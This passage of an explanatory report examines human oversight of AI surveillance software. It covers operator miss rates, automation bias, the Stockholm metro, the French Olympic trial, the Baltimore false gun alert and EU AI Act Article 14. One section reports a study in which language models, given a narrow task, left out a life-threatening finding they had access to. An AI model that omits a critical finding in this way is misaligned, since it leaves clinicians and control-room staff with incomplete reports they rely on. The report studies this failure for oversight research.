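|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 39 | 27 | 52% | 59% |
| 18 | 18 | 12 | 68% | 86% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. In that scenario the software flagged every real event, but people using the red boxes still missed a third of them. Participants said that other flagged events ended while they were looking at a false alert. Hotspot's central panel probably helped by letting people dismiss false alerts faster.

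The less sensitive software raised far fewer false alerts but also missed more than half of the real events. People using it did significantly worse with both displays. The averages that Nguyen and colleagues report imply that people found about 36 per cent of events with red boxes and 40 per cent with Hotspot in these two scenarios. In this experiment, the reduction in false alerts did not make up for the events the software missed. It might in a real control room, where false alerts continue for months.

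Averaged over all four scenarios, the software flagged 67 per cent of the real events, while participants found 48 per cent with red boxes and 56 per cent with Hotspot. Participants did help by filtering out most of the false alerts. About 39 per cent of the software's alerts were false, but only around a tenth of participants' clicks were on videos without a real event. The true share of wrong clicks may be slightly higher, because the researchers excluded two people who clicked wrongly too often, and false alerts might have encouraged those clicks.

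The experiment was much more hectic than most surveillance work, with an alert every four seconds on average in the 18-event scenario. The results apply best to busy moments when several alerts arrive together, and they can't show whether people would become complacent over a long, quiet shift.

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, asked 30 people, half of them trained, to watch 20 minutes of crowd footage and point out abnormal behaviour that could disturb the crowd. Everyone watched first without help and, two weeks later, with software that marked abnormal behaviour. With the software, the trained group missed an average of 18 fewer incidents and the untrained group 15 fewer. The untrained group also made about nine more mistakes with the software, while the trained group's mistakes did not increase significantly.

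Everyone did the unaided session first, apparently with the same video, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from remembering the incidents. The comparison between trained and untrained people is fairer because the researchers assigned them to groups at random. Without software, trained people missed about 26 fewer incidents than untrained people, a larger difference than the software made in either group. Software may therefore not be the best choice for a manager who can afford only one improvement.

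### More events caught, or different events missed

These results are easier to compare if we separate flagged events from unflagged ones. Let a be the share of real events that the software flags, K the share of flagged events that the operator recognises and acts on, and U the share of unflagged events that the operator finds anyway. The total share of events caught is:

D = aK + (1 − a)U

A hypothetical operator catches 40 per cent of events without software. With alerts, the same operator acts on 90 per cent of flagged events but finds only 10 per cent of the others. If the software flags 60 per cent of events, the total rises to 58 per cent (54 + 4). If it flags only 35 per cent, the total falls slightly, to 38 per cent. Alerts can therefore raise the total even when they make the operator much worse at finding unflagged events, provided the software flags enough of them.

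The formula also shows that a system misses more real events when a person must confirm every alert. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model of computer-security alerts in which the software detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and a human analyst is 90 per cent accurate. Having the analyst check every alert instead of only a few reduces the false-alarm rate from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but it also reduces detection from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent because the analyst rejects some real attacks. These results are calculated from assumed numbers, but the same effect will occur wherever alerts need approval from a person who makes mistakes.

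The most encouraging evidence from a working system comes from the Stockholm metro. Fredin-Knutzén, Hadlaczky and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance*, studied software introduced at 14 of the 100 stations in October 2021. The software raises an alarm when someone enters the track area or stands at the edge of the platform. A safety officer checks the picture and, if the danger looks real, alerts a traffic controller, who can warn the train driver and switch off the power.

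In the nearly 12 years before the change, these 14 stations averaged 4.7 suicides and suicide attempts on the tracks per year. In the following year there were two, neither fatal. At the other 86 stations, the number rose from an average of 9.2 to 12. In their main analysis, the researchers estimate that the rate at the stations with the software fell to about a third of what it would otherwise have been. They found no sign that incidents had moved to neighbouring stations.

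There were too few incidents to tell how large the benefit was. If nothing had changed at the 14 stations, there would still have been about a 15 per cent chance of two or fewer incidents in a year. The estimate depends partly on the increase elsewhere, and the transport authority chose the 14 stations because they had more trespassing. The study is still more useful than most evaluations of surveillance software because it measured harm to people rather than the number of alerts or operators' opinions of them.

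Stockholm's system had several advantages over software designed to detect suspicious behaviour in a street. A person on the tracks is easy to define and clearly in danger, and the safety officer knows what to do. Such alerts probably improve total detection, because few people could watch every platform continuously and anyone who did would seldom see an incident. The software still missed one of the two incidents because the image resolution was too low. Fredin-Knutzén and colleagues also point out that the system can't prevent an incident when the danger becomes visible only moments before a train arrives, because staff have no time to respond.

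## Events that neither the software nor the operator is looking for

Stockholm's metro software covers only the tracks and the platform edge. If a passenger collapses on a bench further back, the software raises no alarm, and a safety officer who waits for alarms may never look at that platform.

A detector built for listed events scores a picture only for those events. A gun detector, for example, learns from labelled pictures what guns look like and measures how closely any part of a new picture resembles one. A picture of a collapsed man correctly gets a low score because nothing in it resembles a gun. Lowering the alert threshold won't help detect him either, because it mostly adds alerts for umbrellas and phones.

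Some software instead learns what normal video looks like and flags departures from it. Newer versions let users describe in words what should count as abnormal. In *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, Song and Lee (2026) found that some of these detectors largely ignore the description. They tested whether the detectors scored video of the described event as more abnormal than video of other crimes and accidents. One detector, LaGoVAD, got 41 to 49 per cent of these comparisons right on three collections of video, where guessing would get 50 per cent right.

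This defect could help with unexpected events, since a detector set to detect shootings would also give an explosion a high score. But staff couldn't turn off the alerts they didn't want. The tests also used only events from standard datasets, so they don't show that such a detector would flag a new kind of event.

Vision-language models take pictures and a written instruction and answer in words, so they can describe events that nobody has listed. Eltahir, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn in *GridVAD* that these models alternate between missing events and inventing them when used directly as detectors on surveillance video. They propose using the model only to suggest what looks odd, then using other software to locate it in the picture and follow it from frame to frame.

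### Models that leave out what nobody asked about

An AI model that can describe anything may still describe only what its instructions mention. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short written descriptions of chest scans, each including a nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The study used three instructions: a focused one to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, an open one to report all clinically significant findings, and a strict one to report only the nodule. Two language models then checked whether each answer mentioned the life-threatening finding.

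With the open instruction, the models mentioned it nearly every time. Shin first tested four models and then ran 24 of the descriptions on three more powerful ones. The nodule task gave these results:

| Model | Descriptions | Mentioned the dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 24 (9 usable) | 0% |
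| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 0–9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 83–96% |

The ranges for the last two models cover both the focused and strict instructions. The other figures are for the focused instruction. Under the strict instruction, the first four models never mentioned the danger.

Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the danger in 96 per cent of cases even when Shin forbade it to mention other findings and told it that doing so would count as failure. GPT-5 was also a leading model from its maker but mentioned nothing, so greater capability doesn't explain the difference.

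The figures for the two GPT-4o models may be somewhat too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and the judges read whole answers, these models mentioned the finding in 19 to 20 per cent of cases, still far below their rate with the open instruction.

In a second experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, which made 48 pictures. Shin asked the first four models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything in the picture. While counting, the two GPT-4o models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When describing everything, the four models mentioned it in 79 to 96 per cent of cases. Shin later discovered that two of the images weren't X-rays and that two others were duplicates, but leaving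 these out barely changed the results.

Longer answers seem more likely to mention the danger. With a single narrow question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned it. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku mentioned the danger in 88 per cent of cases, although the GPT-4o models still never did.

Shin is the study's only author, and no radiologist checked the judgements. The experiments used text and still images rather than surveillance video, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios, where the danger the models were not asked about was something like a child entering the road. When instructed to report on the vehicle ahead, the first four models mentioned the danger in 58 to 97 per cent of cases. Models may therefore be less likely to omit a dramatic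 event on a street camera than a finding in a medical report.

### Whether the models merely obeyed

One could object that the models did what Shin asked. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, since being told to count passes gives them an attentional set. On this view, the models fail to report the danger because they follow the instruction, and their responses to the open instruction show that they could have reported it.

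The reply overlooks that Shin didn't ask the models a follow-up question after the narrow task. Experimenters who study people ask them afterwards whether they noticed anything else, and those who missed the gorilla say no. In the text experiment, the description stated the dangerous finding in words, so a model asked about it would very probably have mentioned it. The result therefore looks more like an operator noticing something and not reporting it than like inattentional blindness.

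Results under the strict instruction show little beyond obedience. Results under the focused instruction are better evidence, because a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't rule out mentioning a collapsed lung, and a competent doctor would mention it.

Research on the intermediate calculations of vision-language models suggests that the task affects more than the wording of the answer. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built a tool that detects which concepts are present in these calculations. They found information there about objects and their colours, and found that the question affects which of these concepts are most accessible just before the model answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) examined a related failure, in which models go along with a request that conflicts with the picture, such as one that mentions an object that isn't there. According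 to Shin, the models in that study could recognise such problems when explicitly prompted.

The objection therefore weakens the comparison with human inattentional blindness but not the practical concern. If a model follows a suspect as instructed and doesn't report a man lying on the pavement, the control room gets no alert, whatever the reason. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, because staff can give the model the same picture again with a broader instruction, while a person can't recover what they missed by answering another question.

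### Open-ended watching of video

Models are still unreliable when they are instructed to look for any danger rather than a specific event. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 740 clips, some from surveillance and smart-home cameras. In 481 clips an accident was about to happen, for example a baby climbing over the rail of a crib, and the other 259 were harmless. The models received the video in three-second pieces and had to warn of any danger without being told what kind to expect.

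The strictest measure required a model's first warning to come after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident, and to name the right cause. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 20 per cent of the dangerous clips. It gave some warning before the accident in 94 per cent, but often too early or about the wrong thing. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to help choose the clips. Models that did better on the strictest measure also tended to raise more false alarms.

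The results were better for home and surveillance cameras than for driving. Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56 per cent of the dangerous home and surveillance clips and raised false alarms on 23 per cent of the harmless ones. For driving, the figures were 6 and 82 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home tends to look unusual, while traffic just before a crash looks like ordinary traffic. A busy street may be closer to the driving clips in this respect.

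The wording of an open question matters too. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sports to Safety*, used 2,888 sports videos, of which 2,440 contained an accident. They stopped each accident video at the first sign of trouble and each safe video at its most vigorous moment. They then asked either whether there was any danger or, more neutrally, what was happening and what deserved attention. From their figures we can calculate how well two of the models told the videos apart:

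| Model and question | Warned before an accident | Warned on a safe video | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, neutral | 64% | 28% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, danger | 67% | 59% | 0.2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8, neutral | 59% | 13% | 1.4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8, danger | 88% | 88% | 0.0 |

When asked about danger, Doubao warned equally often whether or not an accident was coming, so its warnings did not help predict accidents. The neutral question produced fewer but much more informative warnings. Models also did better once the accident was clearly visible. GPT-5 then mentioned a hazard in 92 per cent of the accident videos, even with the neutral question. Much of what control-room staff want to catch, such as a person lying on the ground, is already visible and therefore easier to detect.

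Neither benchmark included a narrow task such as following one person, so they don't show whether the omissions that Shin found also occur in video.

### When both miss the same event

Suppose that software misses 10 per cent of events and a person watching the same cameras misses 30 per cent. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 3 per cent get past both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) does this with a person who misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI system that misses 30, and gets a joint failure rate of 6 per cent. The multiplication is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss an event when the software has missed it. The general formula is:

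P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(person misses, given that the software missed)

In the notation of the previous section, the share of events that both the software and the person miss is (1 − a)(1 − U). If their misses are independent, this is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 per cent. If the person looks only where the software raises an alert, they miss nearly every unflagged event, however good their eyesight. The second factor is then close to 1, and the share missed rises to nearly 10 per cent.

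Testing the software and the person separately can't reveal whether they tend to miss the same events. Suppose the software misses 10 per cent of events, and the person misses 60 per cent of those and 27 per cent of the rest. The person's overall miss rate is about 30 per cent, but 6 per cent of events get past both, twice the 3 per cent predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

Automation complacency is one reason for shared misses. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes independence as an idealised case in which neither the person nor the algorithm has access to the other's output. Even that isn't enough if some events are hard for both. Imagine that half of all events happen in good light and half in the dark. The software misses 2 per cent of the first kind and 18 per cent of the second, and the person misses 10 and 50 per cent. Their overall miss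 rates are again 10 and 30 per cent. If neither influences the other, the share that both miss is:

½(0.02 × 0.10) + ½(0.18 × 0.50) = 4.6 per cent

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes the same point about subgroups of cases and image flaws that mislead both the person and the model.

In breast screening, the 2003 study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested software on the earlier mammograms of 31 women whose cancers were found after a negative screening. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers where reviewers judged that the original reader had made a plain error, but only 5 of the 20 where the images showed minimal signs. So it could catch many human oversights, but it mostly missed the cancers that were hard for everyone to detect. It also marked something on 73 of 89 healthy cases, which would have given a reader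 good reason to distrust it.

More recent data suggest that people and software fail somewhat differently. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) found that AI and people missed similar types of cancerous growth. But reviewers rated 26 per cent of the human misses as very visible in retrospect, compared with 17 per cent of the AI misses. The study concentrated on cases where the two disagreed, so it doesn't show how often both miss the same cancer.

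A shared instruction could also lead a person and a vision-language model to neglect the same places. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave two models 4,887 scenes and asked where they would look, either to find a particular object or to remember the scene. In scenes that contained the object, the search locations that one model, Qwen, chose correlated at 0.73 with where people looked during the same search, but at 0.15 with where people looked when viewing freely. If a manager tells the operator and the model to find a man in a red jacket, they may well concentrate on the same parts of the picture.

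People may also give too much weight to agreement with the software. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which someone treats their own judgement and the AI's as independent evidence when the two overlap. An operator who glances at a dark car park and sees nothing may feel reassured by the lack of an alert, although the darkness could explain both.

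Several measures could reduce the number of events that both the software and the operator miss. An operator who checks some cameras without seeing the alerts can't be reassured by their absence. This doesn't help when the picture is too dark for anyone, but a second camera angle or a phone call from a passer-by could. The operator's instructions should also differ from the software's list. If the same manager writes both and forgets to include people collapsing, neither the software nor the operator will be looking for that. To measure the second factor in the formula, a manager could stage events that the software is known to miss and count how many the operator finds.

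### A second, open-ended reviewer

Software could also do the second check. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 24 of GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, none of which mentioned the danger, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any critical finding that the reports had left out. It flagged the danger in all 24 cases. On 24 similar descriptions without a second danger, it raised three false alerts. These concerned matters such as the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and none described an acute finding that wasn't there.

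With so few cases, the true recovery rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, and the false-alert rate anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. The task was also easier than monitoring video, because the description stated the danger in words, whereas in video the second model would first have to recognise it in the picture. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) showed that models could fail at this step even when asked directly. GPT-4o scored only 47.6 out of 100 at naming how an obviously odd object in a photograph differed from the others. Newer models may do better, but a broader question can't help a model report something it is unable to recognise.

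A control room also has to decide which footage the second model should review. If the model checks only the clips that the first system flags, it may detect a collapsed man behind a suspected shoplifter, but it will miss any event on a camera that raised no alert unless it checks the other feeds too. In the example room with 500 cameras, checking each camera once a minute makes 720,000 checks a day. At Shin's false-alert rate, that would produce about 90,000 false alerts a day, compared with 72 from the original software. Other tests suggest that the models they examined are unlikely to have a much lower rate. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), nearly all models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had inserted none.

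More detailed instructions can help, but they reintroduce a list of things to look for. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), models often overlooked hidden hazards in pictures, and giving them written safety policies for each category of hazard typically cut the failure rate by at least 20 per cent. Such policies should help with the hazards they cover, but the result doesn't show that models would get better at finding others.

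Cost limits how often the second model can be used. At May 2026 prices, Zhao and colleagues estimated that analysing all the video from one camera in three-second clips would cost between $49 and $109 a day with the cheaper open models, and up to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7. Analysing one three-second clip per minute would cut these costs to a twentieth, but a 30-second mugging would have about a 55 per cent chance of appearing in an analysed clip.

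It may be more practical to use the second model to suggest where the operator should look next. If the operator has time for 100 extra looks a day, the software could rank the feeds by how unusual they seem and offer only the top 100. A wrong suggestion would take a few seconds of the operator's time, and the operator would look at some feeds that had raised no alert. None of these studies tested this arrangement, so its effect on joint misses is unknown.

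## Relying on a human check in law and in practice

Laws on automated surveillance often call for "human oversight", which can mean confirming or canceling alerts, looking for events the software didn't flag, or noticing that the software itself has gone wrong. Someone may do one of these jobs well and hardly do the others.

To confirm an alert, an operator looks at one picture that the software has chosen and answers one question, such as whether an object is a gun. This takes seconds and needs little searching. The main risks are automation bias and alert fatigue.

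Looking for unflagged events is much harder because the operator has no hint about what to look for or where, and alerts keep interrupting the search. Inattentional blindness matters most for this job.

An operator has to follow the software's behaviour over days or weeks to notice that it has gone wrong. Suppose a knock turns a camera slightly, so that the zone where the software looks for intruders now covers a wall. A flood of false alerts would reveal the fault, but if the alerts stop, the operator could take it for a quiet week. In the example control room with 500 cameras, each camera produces about one false alert a week. If these come at random, a working camera has a 37 per cent chance of producing none in a week and a 5 per cent chance of producing none in three weeks, so about 25 of the 500 cameras would be silent for three weeks by chance. Nobody can keep track of this in their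 head, so regular technical checks would help more than an attentive operator.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

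Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Being aware of a bias may not reduce it much, just as urging people to be especially attentive did not reduce the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch.

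The Act's description of automation bias also covers only the output a system produces, so it leaves out operators who trust the lack of an alert. The power to override the software is useless when the software has raised no alert. An unflagged event might count as "unexpected performance", which overseers should be able to detect, but the article doesn't mention searching for what the system missed and is much better suited to the job of confirming alerts.

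Article 14 does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, the rules for many high-risk uses, including law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act partly because technical standards and national preparations were late. The amended *Article 113* sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, and AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the same date.

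### Two people to judge a face

When police use live facial recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judge each match before they approach anyone. Their job is almost entirely to confirm alerts, since few people could memorise a long watchlist and pick out a face the software missed. Edakoth and colleagues found that judging matches can be hard, especially at strict thresholds.

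Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes this use of facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

The benefit depends on how independent the two judgements are. Suppose an officer accepts 30 per cent of false matches and 90 per cent of true ones. If two such officers judge independently and both must agree, they accept 9 per cent of false matches and 81 per cent of true ones. If the second officer always agrees with the first, the figures stay at 30 and 90 per cent. The word "separately" suggests independent judgements, but the article doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first's verdict.

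The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Another article of the Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people. Where police may use it, the exception could still let them rely on a single officer's judgement.

### The French Olympic trial

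France authorised its own trial of automated surveillance in a law of 19 May 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The law allowed software to analyse video from security cameras and drones in real time, solely to protect large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), describes the software as an aid to human decisions and never a substitute for them. The need for such an aid is clear at the national railway company, SNCF, which has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators.

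The Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. RATP's figures for the Olympics show how much a person has to filter out:

| Type of alert | Alerts | Technically correct | Relevant to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 1 |

Three quarters of the alerts were technically correct, but only 14 of the 2,085 were relevant to operations. An alert for a maintenance worker on the tracks, for example, is correct but needs no response. SNCF had the same problem with alerts for abandoned objects. Of its 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false, 81 showed cleaning equipment, and 21 were useful.

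The Paris police did better during the Paralympics, when 55 of 431 detections led the command room to act. Their definition of a useful alert may have differed from RATP's, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms, and one municipal police officer per shift had to deal with them. If it ran throughout the 12-day festival, an alarm arrived every 28 seconds on average. The officers processed 25,639 of the alarms, none of which required anyone to go to the scene, and never got to the other 11,555. At that rate, an officer can barely confirm alerts, let alone search for events the software did not flag. For later events, Cannes raised the alert threshold and chose better-placed cameras. The alerts still contained many errors, but staff found the workload much more manageable.

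The software was particularly bad at detecting people who had fallen. In Paris, it confused them with any object of a similar size, so the police dropped this function before the Games. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Even with "collapsed person" on the list of events, the software may therefore not help an operator find one.

The trial produced much less information about what the software missed. According to the Comité d'évaluation, finding missed events would have required someone to watch all the video and compare it with the alerts, and the participants rarely had the staff or time. SNCF checked incident records from its command post and found no event that the software should have flagged. This is only mildly reassuring, because an event that nobody noticed wouldn't be in those records either.

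The committee found a simpler check at one Paralympic site, where the software had detected two police patrols entering a restricted zone. Nobody had checked whether any other patrols had entered. When the committee asked, it learned that only two had.

A lack of alerts was often hard to interpret. RATP had set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that there were no such alerts during the Olympics, so their absence is little guide to what crowds were doing. Staff had also calibrated the software on fine days, and heavy rain at the start of the Games disrupted it so badly that they temporarily switched it off on some cameras.

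The alerts named the type of event but didn't mark it in the picture. RATP would have liked a marker, which could save time and help explain false alerts. SNCF preferred operators to analyse the picture without being influenced by the software. SNCF's caution makes sense given the experiments on automation bias, but operators have to search more of the picture without a marker, and the alert still leads them to expect a particular type of event.

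The committee concluded that the system had limited but real operational value. The original authorisation ran until 31 March 2025. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to extend the trial. An information report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, also concluded that it was too early to judge the system and that an extension was justified. An Assemblée nationale opinion on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games later considered using the system at those Games.

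### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software flagged a teenager's bag of crisps as a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Human reviewers correctly identified the alert as false within two minutes, but armed police still arrived.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7.04 p.m. By 7.06, two school safety managers and an official working with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station because it was after hours. Police arrived at 7.23.

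Under the school system's rules, only its safety department could confirm an alert and call the police. Principals and other staff received alerts and cancellations for information only. In this case 15 people received the notification, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a report by the state's inspector general for education. Sending alerts to more people gives them more chances to recognise a real gun, but also creates more ways for someone to restart a false alert after it has been cancelled.

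The principal had opened the alert from a text message, then paused the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that someone viewing the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation message when zooming in on the student's hand. Missing the message would be much like inattentional blindness if it was still visible, but not if zooming in had hidden it, because the principal could not have seen it at that moment. The principal said they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

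In November 2026 four students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to the account of their complaint in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, Omnilert also had human reviewers, who missed the error and passed the alert on. If so, the first human check failed and the second caught the error, but the principal still sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's police officer more than ten minutes after it was cancelled. According to the complaint, police pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched them.

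The students accuse Omnilert of negligence and the school system of using the software "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The case could therefore lead a Maryland court to consider what a human check must include, with no specific rule like Article 14 to apply.

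The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. These steps would probably have helped more at Kenwood than another reviewer, because three people had already reached the right decision. The inspector general recommended more training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the company's app instead of text messages.

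### Whether human oversight is a safeguard

Defenders of human oversight argue that people supply context, take responsibility for decisions and stop false alerts. The French and Maryland cases partly support this argument. RATP needed people to separate the 14 relevant alerts from more than 2,000 others, and the reviewers in Baltimore County quickly recognised the mistake. A system that contacted the police without such checks would cause far more harm.

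Critics think the mere presence of a person can make a system seem safer than it is. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies expect, and that a nominal check then legitimises a system nobody can properly supervise. He wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly warn of an "illusion of human control" when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

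During the French trial, SNCF's operators caught a trespasser in a railway tunnel after the software raised an alert. An operator checked the live picture and sent security staff. The official record of the offence names the operator but doesn't mention the software. A defender of the human check would say that a person made the decision and can be held responsible for it. A critic would reply that the record hides the software's part in choosing whom the operator looked at.

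The defenders have the better case when operators only confirm alerts, as long as there are few enough to examine and a cancellation stops the response. The critics have the better case on events the software doesn't flag, because a few dozen operators cannot supervise 70,000 cameras, and nothing in the French evaluation suggests that the operators found much of what the software missed. A government that cites "human oversight" as protection against missed emergencies hasn't tested whether it works.

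### Oversight as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. The overseer gathers evidence that something is wrong until there is enough to justify intervening. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment.

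The framework helps explain why similar-looking failures need different remedies. At Kenwood, the school system had sent a cancellation showing that the alert was false, but the principal didn't notice it in time. In Cannes, the officers had access to every alarm but not enough time to examine them all. When a camera that nobody is watching records an event and the system doesn't flag it, the overseer never sees it, so better training in how to interpret alerts won't help.

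Gaube and her co-authors also distinguish real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which developers or other staff look for patterns over many decisions and can retrain or redesign the system. Noticing when a camera's detector has stopped working is mostly a task for systemic oversight, because an operator sees one alert at a time, while someone reviewing a month of records can see that a camera has raised no alerts.

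The researchers applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to surveillance. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The two-person rule for facial recognition carries the same risk. The template can expose a bad design before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

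### Testing the people who check

Records of everyday work are a poor measure of how well people check alerts. Baltimore County's software had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would have missed every real gun but still been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Planted events can expose such a reviewer. Suppose managers mix 20 staged clips of real guns into the alerts, and a reviewer confirms 18 of them along with 10 of 200 ordinary false alerts. H is then 0.90 and FA is 0.05, so:

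d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64) = 2.9

c = −½[1.28 + (−1.64)] = 0.18

This reviewer tells guns from other objects well and is only slightly reluctant to say yes. The reviewer who cancels everything would get none of the 20 right. The tests should come without warning, because people who know they are being tested will probably look more carefully than usual. They should also be infrequent, so that they don't hide the prevalence effect.

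The Comité d'évaluation wanted French staff to stage abandoned objects, fires and intrusions to find out whether the software detected them. The same events could also test operators if managers recorded separately what the software flagged and what people found unaided. If the software missed 30 staged events and operators found three of them, the true share of such events that operators find could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that operators miss most of what the software misses.

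To test whether anyone notices a fault, managers could switch off the software on one low-risk camera and count the days until someone reports it. A test with a staged weapon needs more care, because everyone who could send armed officers would have to know how to recognise a test, and a message telling people to stand down may not reach them in time, as Kenwood shows.

Spot audits, in which an independent person checks a sample of past work, avoid this danger. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. Before any output from an AI camera system left the control room, the operator would have to declare its purpose to an independent body. Unannounced audits would then compare the declarations with what the operator released. Fujii wants to deter misuse, such as claiming to look for a missing child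 while tracking someone else, so his audits wouldn't show whether operators notice events.

Auditors could adapt the idea by re-examining a random sample of cancelled alerts without seeing the original decisions. Random sampling would work less well for events the software didn't flag, because they are rare. The example control room records 12,000 hours of video a day and has one serious incident every four days, and the software misses a tenth of these incidents. Auditors who picked footage at random would have to watch about 480,000 hours, on average, to find one it missed.

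Auditors can work far more efficiently by starting from incidents that came to light in other ways, such as through ambulance calls, police reports or complaints. They can then find the matching footage and check whether the software raised an alert and whether an operator had the camera open. SNCF did part of this with its command-post records. Records from outside the control room would be better, because they can include events that nobody in the room noticed.
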